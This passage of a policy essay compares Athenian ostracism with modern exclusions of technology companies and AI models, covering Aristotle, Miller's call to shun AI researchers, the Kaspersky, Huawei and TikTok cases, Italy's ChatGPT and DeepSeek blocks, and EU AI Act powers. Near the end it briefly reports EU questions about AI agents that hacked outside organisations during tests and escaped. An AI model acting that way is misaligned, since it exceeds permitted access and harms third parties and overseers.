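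The ready-made sherds naming Themistocles show that somebody had picked the target and put people to work before the voters arrived, so the result depended on organisation as well as opinion. They do not prove fraud, because many Athenians found writing difficult, and a man who accepted one may have wanted Themistocles gone anyway. Votes could also be split among more than two men. Sickinger (2017), in *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora*, published a deposit of more than 150 sherds from the mid-480s that named five candidates. With votes so divided, a disciplined faction could have decided the outcome, particularly if Plutarch was right about the threshold.

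### Aristotle's defence, and his doubts

Aristotle argued in *Politics* that a city may sometimes remove a person who has done nothing wrong. Citizens take turns at governing and obeying, and laws suit people who are roughly equal. If one person's virtue and political ability exceed everyone else's beyond comparison, it would be unjust to treat him as an equal and ridiculous to make laws for him. Democracies, he wrote, value equality above everything, so they temporarily banish those who "predominate too much" through wealth, the number of their friends or other political influence.

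Aristotle thought that every kind of government faced this problem. When the tyrant Thrasybulus sent a messenger to ask the tyrant Periander for advice, Periander said nothing and cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. Aristotle found the same reasoning in painting and choral singing. A painter will not leave a figure with one foot too large, however beautiful the foot, and a chorus-master will not admit someone who sings louder or better than all the rest. The singer has done nothing wrong but is out of proportion to the choir. Aristotle accepted that where someone's superiority is acknowledged, the argument for ostracism has "a kind of political justice".

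He had reservations about ostracism. He thought it would be better for a lawmaker to design the state so that it never needed the remedy, and he noted that cities had used it for factional purposes instead of the good of their constitutions. A bad government might find ostracism expedient, and just from its own point of view, but that did not make it just without qualification. In the best state, he thought, it would be wrong to expel someone who stood out for virtue, and everyone should obey such a person as a king.

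Few modern readers will accept the last point, since they would want elections and courts to constrain even a very good ruler. The complaint about factions is harder to answer, and the stories of Aristides and Hyperbolus support it. The argument from proportion explains why a powerful person's position might trouble a community of equals, but not how likely he is to abuse it. Excluding him also deprives the community of his abilities, just as Aristotle's choir sounds more even but worse without its best singer.

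### Mild exile, punishment and outlawry

Historians disagree about what ostracism was for. The fear of tyranny explains the first cases but not all the later ones, and Athens already had much harsher penalties, including death, for people it suspected of treason or of aiming at tyranny. The city could also hold only one ostracism a year, on a fixed schedule, and remove only one man. The University of Giessen researchers conclude that ostracism was therefore no use against an acute threat, and compare it to a sword hanging over anyone who wanted to be more than the people allowed.

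Forsdyke, in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy*, offers an explanation for the mildness of ostracism. Before the democracy, elite Greek families seized power by driving out their rivals, who could later return and do the same. Ostracism transferred the decision about exile from those families to the people, who sent away one man for a limited time and let him keep his property. Forsdyke therefore sees the practice as mainly symbolic. Its moderation contrasted with the elites' earlier conduct, and it discouraged politicians from letting their feuds grow into civil war.

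Kuokkanen finds this reading too narrowly political. She suggests, based partly on the insults scratched on the sherds, that voters were isolating men who had broken the community's norms and expected them to come back improved. She also doubts that ostracism was as gentle as it looks, because Greeks regarded exile as suffering and the city had leverage over a man whose family and estate stayed in Athens.

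The people's control over exile can also be described as democratic self-defence, meaning the steps a democracy takes against those who might overthrow it, before they have broken any law. Modern democracies that defend themselves this way usually ban extremist parties, often through a court. In Athens, ordinary voters decided, exile ended automatically, and the exile's supporters could keep arguing for his policies. Malkopoulou, in *Ostracism and Democracy*, describes ostracism as both a continuation of the old aristocratic politics of exile and a break with it, because it gave the power to the people. She suggests that opinions about ostracism remain divided partly because it symbolises democratic power over elites.

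Judicial exile differed from ostracism because it followed from an offence. A man who committed premeditated murder lost his property, while one who killed unintentionally had to leave but kept his goods, which nobody could lawfully plunder. Athens also imposed *atimia*, the loss of public status, for offences that included trying to set up a tyranny. Full *atimia* barred a man from the Assembly, public office, the courts and the Agora, though he could stay in the country. Outlawry, as in medieval law, removed all legal protection, so anyone could attack the outlaw or take his goods without penalty.

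In Thucydides' account, which CSUN includes, a criminal accusation, rather than his ostracism, made Themistocles a fugitive. After he was ostracised, around 471, he lived openly in Argos and travelled around the Peloponnese. Then the Spartans accused him of plotting with Persia. The Athenians agreed to have him punished and sent men to arrest him wherever they found him, so he had to flee.

### If the target is a company

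A large AI developer fits Aristotle's description of those who predominate through wealth, friends and influence. Without breaking any law, it may run systems that a government depends on and have close ties to the officials who oversee it. But most recent exclusions of AI models are based on the concern that customers will misuse them, and quarantine is a closer analogy for those cases. Ostracism is relevant to the rarer claim that a company has itself become too powerful.

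Like ostracism, an exclusion order involves no legal finding of guilt, though the public may still infer one. Athenians understood that ostracism happened to important men, which is why Plutarch could write that they considered it too great an honour for Hyperbolus. Customers and investors are unlikely to see an exclusion order as a sign of importance.

Modern governments could also usefully copy ostracism's fixed term. An excluded company would know when it could return, without having to persuade the officials who had removed it. But ostracism's ten years would be far too long. At Moonshot AI's reported pace of one major release every six months, a ten-year ban would cover about twenty releases. An exiled landowner could also live on the income from his estate, whereas a ban would stop the activity that earns a developer its money. A closer equivalent would bar the company from releasing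 more capable models for, say, a year, but let it keep selling those already in use.

Other features of ostracism do not transfer well. Thousands of Athenians had to vote before anyone was exiled, while a single ministry can exclude a company. This requirement made it harder for one official to remove a personal enemy, although Themistocles evidently did so with the voters' support. A referendum on an AI developer would provide the same safeguard, but it would be a bad way to judge a confidential test of a model's hacking ability. A legislature could more easily adopt the two-stage vote, by deciding whether to use an exclusion power before anyone names a target. Even in Athens this separation was imperfect, because the likely targets were often obvious before the second vote.

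An ostracised man remained an Athenian and kept his house. An excluded domestic developer is in a similar position if it keeps its contracts, patents and access to the courts. It would be closer to an outlaw if the state also refused to enforce its contracts or protect its models from theft. A foreign developer was never a member of the community that excludes it and usually has no vote or representative there. It may therefore need procedural protection more than a domestic company does, though it has a weaker claim to return.

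The exile also had somewhere else to live, and a barred company may likewise be able to move to another country. Whether the move protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. Politics in Athens happened face to face, so a politician living in Argos lost most of his influence over it. Software sold from abroad can still reach the country that banned its maker, and a criminal can use it from anywhere. Exclusion might also push a company's staff and technology towards a rival state. Athenians had the same worry about Aristides, and Themistocles, who had helped to defeat the Persians, did die in their empire.

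Of the seven tests, ostracism does well on legal basis and on a time limit with a way back. It fails on a stated ground, checkable evidence and a hearing, and the Assembly's power of recall was a poor substitute for independent review. Voters could not treat equally powerful men equally, because they could remove only one a year. Necessity is harder to judge, because nobody can know what the exiles would have done if they had stayed. If the US Congress tried to expel a named company by the same method, the company could invoke the constitutional ban on bills of attainder.

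### If the target is an AI system

Exile works because a person can be in only one place, whereas any number of machines can run copies of an AI model at once. Exiling a model from a country would mean deleting or disabling every copy there, and people could still reach copies abroad over the internet unless someone blocked the connection. A developer that has kept the weights private can go further than exile and switch the model off everywhere, but this is impossible with open weights.

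A name also identifies a model less reliably than it identified a citizen. Athenian voters often added the name of a man's father or his home district, which left little doubt about whom they meant. A developer can retrain a model slightly, change its safeguards or release it under another name. An order that named only Fable 5 could have left the same underlying model available as Mythos 5. An order against everything derived from the same weights might also cover harmless versions.

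A model does not change in storage, either. If Kuokkanen is right, Athenians hoped that a man would behave better after exile. A developer can retrain a stored model, but the result is in effect a new model that needs new tests, so the order should depend on those tests and not on a number of years. A fixed date is still useful as a reminder to check whether circumstances have changed.

An AI model was also never a citizen, so it has no share in government to lose. Ostracism suspended a man's share in governing the city and later restored it. As far as anyone has established, the burden of excluding a model falls on its developer and users. The threat of ostracism worked on ambitious people because they understood it and wanted to stay. If the threat of exclusion has a similar effect in AI, it will be on the people who run the companies, so the company is a better match for the Athenian politician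 than the model is.

### Moral stigma against AI developers

Some people have proposed ostracism in the everyday sense of shunning. In a 2023 essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a public backlash in which people would come to see AI research as evil. Researchers would leave the field, investors and suppliers would withdraw, and governments would find it easier to pass strict laws. His examples included landlords refusing to rent to AI researchers and parents disowning children who worked in the field. At that point he took no position on whether this would be good.

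In a later online discussion about how bluntly to warn people of AI risk, Miller argued that those who work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, should be "criticized, stigmatized, ostracized, and punished". He included employees who work on safety at the leading companies. He reasoned that people judge other people as well as abstract risks, so a warning about human extinction sounds insincere if it doesn't blame those responsible. He pointed to the campaigns against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons, and argued that police and soldiers will not enforce a ban they do not believe in. He said researchers could redeem themselves by leaving and speaking publicly about what they had seen.

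The replies were mixed, even among people who share Miller's fears. One participant was willing to call the work evil, but thought that calling a person evil would escalate the conflict and make it harder for that person to change course gradually. Another worried about mistakes, because anyone who helps make an innocent person an outcast owes that person more than an apology. A third argued that stigma works once most people already agree, as with meat eating in largely vegetarian parts of India, but damages a small movement that tries it too early. Miller answered that polls already show widespread concern about AI, and that people only need to realise they are in the majority. An alignment researcher at OpenAI doubted that the tactic would work and said it made him less willing to talk to the people who used it. He objected in particular to comparisons with Nazis made in the discussion.

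Miller's historical examples succeeded, but most of them targeted a practice or a weapon whose harm was already visible. The harm he fears from advanced AI is still a forecast, and many of the people he would shun believe they are reducing it. Shunning could also drive people like the OpenAI researchers who voiced safety concerns before the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra out of the industry, and the researchers who stayed would probably be less inclined to object.

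Shunning also lacks the limits that made Athenian ostracism tolerable. It has no quorum and no cap on the number of targets, and it does not protect a person's home or income. Miller offers a way back only to those who publicly turn against their former employers, whereas an ostracized Athenian could return after ten years without renouncing anything.

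## Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok: excluding a company for what it might do

The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, so Congress cannot exile a man by name as Athenian voters could. In England, these bills were acts of Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. American courts also apply the ban to lesser penalties, including imprisonment, confiscation, banishment and exclusion from a profession.

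Since 2017 Congress has passed laws against three foreign-owned technology companies by name: Kaspersky, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei, and TikTok, the video platform then owned by ByteDance, which has operations in China. Each company went to court and lost. The judges did not require proof in any of these cases that the company had already done what Congress feared.

### When a burden counts as punishment

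When a law bars a company by name, the dispute is over whether the bar counts as punishment. US courts ask three questions to decide:

1. Is the burden one of the historically recognised punishments, such as banishment?
2. Given the type and severity of the burden, does the law reasonably serve some purpose other than punishment?
3. Does the legislative record show that Congress meant to punish?

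Courts usually give the second question the most weight. A law's stated purpose looks like a pretext if the law imposes a far heavier burden than that purpose requires, or if it applies to only one of several companies in the same position. A law looks less punitive if it expires on a set date, protects the target's procedural rights, or lets the target avoid the burden by correcting the problem.

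This standard is looser than proportionality. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit explained that judges ask whether the burden is so disproportionate to the objective that they can no longer believe the objective was genuine, rather than whether the two are proportionate. Congress can therefore impose a harsher exclusion than it needs to without violating the clause.

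Two older Supreme Court cases illustrate the difference. In 1946 the Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three named federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion. In 1977 it upheld a law that gave the government custody of only Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes. The Court reasoned that he was "a legitimate class of one" because only his materials needed immediate attention.

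The clause restrains legislatures only. A company excluded by a ministry or an agency has to rely mainly on administrative law.

### Kaspersky: removing a risk from government computers

Antivirus software needs broad access to the computer it protects, which would also make it useful to a spy. In 2017 a Homeland Security official gave Congress three reasons to worry about Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow: its software had this access, some of its officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to demand its help. Another witness testified that Russia would not need Kaspersky's cooperation, because it could monitor communications passing through its networks.

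In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. It gave the company about two months to respond before a final decision in December. Kaspersky Lab complained in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* that the department had published the order without first giving it notice or a hearing. Congress then passed a broader ban in the annual defence law, covering all the company's hardware, software and services throughout the federal government from October 2018.

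Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued in its complaint that its exclusion was punishment without a trial. No court had convicted the company of a crime, and Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that it had helped anyone breach a government system.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not think Congress needed such evidence. Russia had shown it was able and willing to attack American government networks, and Kaspersky's products could give it a way in. The court considered removing the software a conventional response to a security risk, given the size of the possible harm and a "not insignificant probability" that it would happen. Its reasoning resembles the expected-harm argument, though nobody put a number on the probability.

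Kaspersky proposed several milder measures, including an expiry date for the ban, a requirement that the company stop operating in Russia, and the ordinary procedure for disqualifying federal contractors. The court found that each would either leave government systems at risk or barely reduce the burden on the company. Disqualification, for instance, would have stopped new contracts but would not have removed the software already on agencies' machines.

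Kaspersky also objected that other cybersecurity companies did business in Russia. In its reply brief, it described the law as "banishing a single company" over concerns that affected others too (Kaspersky Lab, 2018). The judges answered that experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular, and that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first. The same law ordered a wider review of how the government removes suspect products.

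On the historical question, Kaspersky argued that Congress had branded it as disloyal, as earlier legislatures had branded former Confederates and communists. The court replied that those cases involved "flesh-and-blood humans", who have neighbours, families and usually one country in which they can vote. It reasoned that a company manages its reputation as an asset for profit and feels no psychological pain at losing it. The court did not rule out that Congress could brand a company severely enough to punish it, but concluded that this law was only a customer's decision to buy elsewhere.

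The distinction between companies and people is sensible but limited. Although a company feels no shame, its employees can lose their jobs and its owners their savings, even if they have done nothing wrong. The argument about customers was stronger in 2018, when everyone outside the federal government could still buy Kaspersky's products. It would not have justified the Commerce Department's market-wide ban of 2024.

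### Huawei: banishment and the remaining customers

The ban on Huawei reached further into the private market. Under section 889 of the defence law for 2019, federal agencies may not buy certain equipment from Huawei and four other named Chinese companies, contract with businesses that use it, or spend grant and loan money on it. In 2012, after a year-long investigation, a House committee had concluded that Huawei and its rival ZTE could not be "trusted to be free of foreign state influence", though it made no explicit finding of wrongdoing.

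In *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020), Huawei argued before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas that Congress was banishing it by trying to drive it out of the country. The judge disagreed because banishment traditionally meant losing one's citizenship, and often the destruction of a person's "social, cultural, and political existence". Huawei had suffered no such loss, since it could still sell to every private company and individual in the United States and do business in 169 other countries and regions.

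Huawei pointed out that businesses hoping for federal contracts would avoid its equipment. The judge accepted that this might happen but held that the precedents considered only direct bars on working in a profession. Counting only direct bars makes Huawei's remaining freedom to sell look larger than it was. H2O's *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States*, an entry in an online law casebook, includes a question for students about to whom Huawei could realistically sell after losing. The answer depended on how many of the 85 American telephone and internet carriers it supplied wanted federal business or federal money.

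The judge also made the ban sound less permanent than it is. He described section 889 as part of a law that Congress re-examines every year, and noted that the Director of National Intelligence could waive the ban. But the section has no expiry date, and a waiver depends on an official's view of the national interest, so Huawei could not earn one by meeting a published standard.

It had proposed such a standard, under which agencies could buy equipment that passed independent security tests. The House committee had already rejected this idea, because telecommunications networks were so complex that an incomplete or flawed evaluation would create a false sense of security. The same objection applies to tests of AI models. If no test can clear a product, a company that its government distrusts cannot use technical evidence to end its exclusion.

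Huawei's best evidence that Congress meant to punish it came from senators' comments. One had said that the only "fitting punishment" was the death penalty, meaning putting Huawei out of business in the United States. The judge called such comments concerning but attributed them to a few members, not to Congress as a whole. He contrasted the case with a New York law that barred the utility Consolidated Edison from charging its customers for the costs of a power outage. A federal appeals court struck down that law in 2002 because it blamed and penalised the company for one past event. Companies can therefore win these cases, but winning is much harder when the legislature cites only future danger.

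### TikTok: an order to sell

President Trump first tried to exclude TikTok in 2020 under a law on economic emergencies. Federal courts blocked his prohibitions because they exceeded his powers under that law. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred other companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American business. The President could add other apps under foreign control, but only after public notice and a finding that they posed a significant threat. Congress skipped that procedure for TikTok by naming it in the law.

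The government's security concerns were that China might obtain the personal data of 170 million American users and might secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets the content of speech, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law burdens speech without targeting its content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs only an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

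In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. It relied only on the concern about data collection, because a fear of spying is unrelated to what the videos say. TikTok objected that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get it. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. It reasoned that China had spent years collecting data on Americans and that Chinese law could force companies to hand data over, so it was reasonable to infer that China might use TikTok this way even if it had not yet done so.

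The Court did not decide whether the fear of manipulation could have justified the law, because it found that Congress would have passed it anyway over concerns about data. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument. He wrote that what the government calls covert manipulation may be what others call editorial discretion. A government that barred a foreign chatbot for the slant of its answers would face the same problem and could not rely on this decision to solve it.

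The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* reports that the D.C. Circuit had rejected every constitutional challenge to it. The Supreme Court took up only the free speech claim, so its decision adds nothing to case law on bills of attainder.

The option to sell mattered to the outcome. The Court described the law as a conditional ban, lasting only until a sale ended Chinese control. For a sale to qualify, the President had to confirm that it left no operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the video recommendation algorithm. This gave TikTok a clearer way to end its exclusion than Kaspersky or Huawei had. But ByteDance had only 270 days to sell, plus a single extension of at most 90, and the government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days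 was commercially infeasible. ByteDance also needed approval from the Chinese government, whose influence the sale was supposed to end.

TikTok went offline in the United States in January 2025 and soon came back (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). The sale closed in January 2026, about a year after the deadline. Oracle and the investment firms MGX and Silver Lake manage the consortium that now owns the American business. According to Leerssen's *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* (2026), ByteDance kept 19.9%, and affiliates of its existing investors hold another 30.1%. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the new company, so some American legal scholars and policymakers doubt that the deal complies with the law. The parties have not disclosed key details, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

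In *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and Gellis draw the harsher conclusion that the security fears were a moral panic. They see proof in the fact that Americans still use the same app, and that by July 2026 government lawyers had decided federal employees could have it on official devices again. That goes too far, because the Court was concerned with who could get at the data, and the new company is legally responsible for protecting it. But a government that believed the danger was urgent would hardly have waited a year to remove it, and the licensed algorithm leaves part of the original relationship in place.

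### Deference to predictions

The main criticism of these decisions is that they make an exclusion almost impossible to challenge. A company accused of leaking a file can produce its records, but it cannot prove that Moscow or Beijing will never give it an order. If judges also defer to the legislature about how likely that order is, the government may win the case just by naming a hostile state. *The Hidden Issue in Huawei's Suit Against the United States*, a Just Security commentary on the complaint, argues that courts should take seriously a company's claim that Congress has singled it out.

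Defenders of deference can reply that someone has to make the prediction, and judges are poorly equipped to do it. Judges have no intelligence services and no special knowledge of Russian or Chinese intentions, and voters cannot remove federal judges who guess wrong. If courts waited for proof, the damage could happen first. Gorsuch acknowledged that such judgments involve "large elements of prophecy", but found that years of government study had produced compelling reasons for concern.

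The reply is convincing for predictions about what a foreign government will do, but much less so for the facts behind them. Independent experts can examine what a program has access to, what data it sends abroad and whether a technical barrier would stop it. No court examined those facts in Kaspersky's case. The judges dismissed the constitutional claim before any trial of the evidence, and used the congressional hearings only to establish what Congress had been told, not whether it was true. They also dismissed the separate challenge to the Homeland Security order, because the broader law Congress had since passed would have kept Kaspersky out even if the company had won. The law therefore in effect protected the order from review.

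TikTok got a better hearing on the facts. The government had negotiated with ByteDance for years over alternatives to a sale, and TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. The justices also refused to rely on classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. Even so, they heard the case on 10 January and decided it on 17 January, two days before the ban took effect. Gorsuch wrote that he could not claim to be as certain as he would have liked.

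### Foreign and domestic AI developers

In all three cases, the courts found it enough that the product could be used to do serious harm and that a foreign adversary could control or pressure the company that made it. They did not require that the company be willing to cooperate or that the adversary had already tried to exploit it.

A chatbot that sends its users' conversations to servers in China fits this pattern closely, and several governments have restricted DeepSeek over similar concerns. A Chinese model with open weights fits it less well, because an American business can run a downloaded copy on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change that copy. The model could still contain hidden flaws or biases, but a government would have to examine the model to find them, since knowing who owns the developer would not show that they were there.

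The decisions apply much less clearly to an American developer with no foreign controller. If the government only stopped buying its products, the comparison with a customer who shops elsewhere might still hold. A ban on selling to anyone would be harder to defend. The Supreme Court stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A domestic company would also have no foreign owner who could sell it, so Congress would have to offer another way to avoid the ban, such as meeting a safety standard. If rivals sold equally capable models, the company would not be in a class of its own, as the D.C. Circuit said Kaspersky was.

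Milder measures are also more likely to work on American companies. Gorsuch doubted that a ban on sending data abroad would protect TikTok's users, partly because Chinese agents would not fear American fines or prison sentences. The managers of an American company would fear both, and the government can inspect their offices, demand their records and take them to court. An official who wants to exclude such a company has to explain why these measures would not be enough. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic has made this a practical question.

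## Italy's blocking orders and the prohibitions in the EU AI Act

Congress excluded Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok by name. In the European Union, a regulator can block a single service under a general law, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI in advance, whoever makes the system. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a general-purpose model taken off the market.

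### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until it complied with privacy law, and opened an investigation (AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023)). The order effectively blocked the service, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI later described it as an order to "stop offering ChatGPT".

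The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority's president issued the order alone under an emergency rule, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. He did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet first, and OpenAI had no hearing beforehand.

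*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024), a later decision in the same case, sets out the Garante's grounds. OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13, so children might see unsuitable answers.

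The order was therefore only partly pre-emptive. Processing data without a legal basis breaks the law as soon as it happens, even if no one is harmed. The concern about children was a prediction, since the Garante did not have to find a child whom ChatGPT had harmed. But even the breaches of law were only suspected when the block began.

On 11 April the Garante said it would suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April, covering privacy notices, the legal basis for using data, and the rights of users and non-users (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It restored the service on 28 April, after a four-week block, having published more about how it used data, let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante had given OpenAI a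 defined set of faults to repair, whereas Anthropic says it was not given one in June 2026.

### What the block did to programmers

Because the block was sudden, economists could measure some of its effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in other European countries over the same days, to remove the effect of anything that happened across Europe. Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also showed a significant increase in the use of tools to bypass the block.

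*Beyond Code* (2025) reports a smaller loss over the whole period. It matched Italian developers of open-source software with similar developers elsewhere and found that the Italians' productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban. Once the service returned, productivity did not differ significantly from its level before the ban. The two results are more compatible than they look, because the block covered about 20 working days and a 50% loss on two of them would average 5% over the period. This is only a rough check, since the samples and measures differed.

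A block on all AI coding tools would probably have disrupted programmers' work more than the block on ChatGPT did. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), that Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

These studies measure some of the harm the block caused but not its benefit to privacy. People who reached ChatGPT through Tor gained no protection from the block itself. Most of the benefit probably came from the changes OpenAI made to get the block lifted, so the threat of a longer block may have mattered more than the four weeks offline.

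### The fine and the wrong authority

The Garante took until November 2024 to decide that OpenAI had broken the law. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The charges included failing to report the leak to the authority, training models before identifying a legal basis, and failing to run the campaign the Garante had required in 2023. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and promised to appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

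On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). When a company processes data across several EU countries, the GDPR gives the leading role to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally charged the company. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge disagreed, reasoning that jurisdiction is fixed only when an authority makes its final decision, so the Garante should have sent the file to Ireland as soon as the change took effect.

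The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga noted that the judge did not consider whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). Three years after the block, the court had still not tested the grounds for it. The judgment also did not make the block itself unlawful, because the Irish authority had not yet recognised the subsidiary in March 2023.

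The rule sensibly aims to stop national authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same service, but it also lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening a subsidiary in another country. In an emergency, an authority that loses the leading role can still impose provisional measures under Article 66 of the GDPR for up to three months, a time limit that the 2023 order lacked.

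### The order against DeepSeek

The two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot left the Garante much less room to negotiate. When the authority asked how they handled data, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this answer completely insufficient and blocked the service on 30 January 2025, the day it received the reply (Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

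By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but people could still reach the website, as Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company stored users' data in China.

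Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed an immediate and "definitive" limit on DeepSeek's processing of data about people in Italy. "Definitive" is an odd word for an order issued at the start of an investigation, and the Garante reserved the right to take further decisions when the investigation ended. The order has no end date, so the limit remains until the Garante changes it or a court overturns it.

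The order covered DeepSeek's online service but not downloaded copies of its open-weight models. That scope was reasonable because the Garante objected to how the service handled people's data. Leaving out downloaded copies would have been a serious gap if the Garante had feared what the model itself could do.

In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek from government devices. These bans resemble the US government's removal of Kaspersky from federal computers, since each government restricted only what its own staff could use.

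### Banning a practice in advance

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU. For most of them, a regulator only has to show that a system fits the description, because lawmakers have already judged the whole category too dangerous. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. It applies even if an employer proves that the system is accurate or that every employee agreed to its use. The exception is for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy.

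Another ban stops the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places. Lawmakers made three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

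Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. For these purposes, the ban is in effect a requirement for prior authorisation.

Some prohibitions do require evidence of harm. The prohibition on manipulative techniques applies only where a technique causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This condition makes the rule harder to enforce, but without it the rule might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising.

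The ban on reading emotions shows how hard it is to define what to prohibit. It covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban would not cover an employer that inferred its workers' moods from the wording of their emails, although the workers might find this just as intrusive. A harmless system that inferred moods from faces would be illegal unless it met the exception.

### Removing a general-purpose model

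A list of banned practices is of little use against a model that can do thousands of things, most of them harmless. For such models the AI Act gives the Commission powers to act case by case, which it exercises through its AI Office. Some US bills would create comparable blocking powers. The European process can involve four steps:

1. The Commission asks the provider, usually the developer, for documents and other information.
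2. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model if this information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts (RGPD's *Article 92*).
3. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.
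4. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls the last step a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to request better safeguards. A court would probably prevent this by applying the principle of proportionality, but the lawmakers should have put the condition in the text.

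Providers have fairly strong procedural rights. When the Commission requests access to a model, including its source code, it must state the legal basis, its reasons and a deadline (Blue Note Logic's *Article 92*). The Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, also gives providers the protections in Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on unsafe products. That article requires authorities to give exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an emergency they may act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also go to the EU courts. However, Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction.

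These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests.

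As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January.

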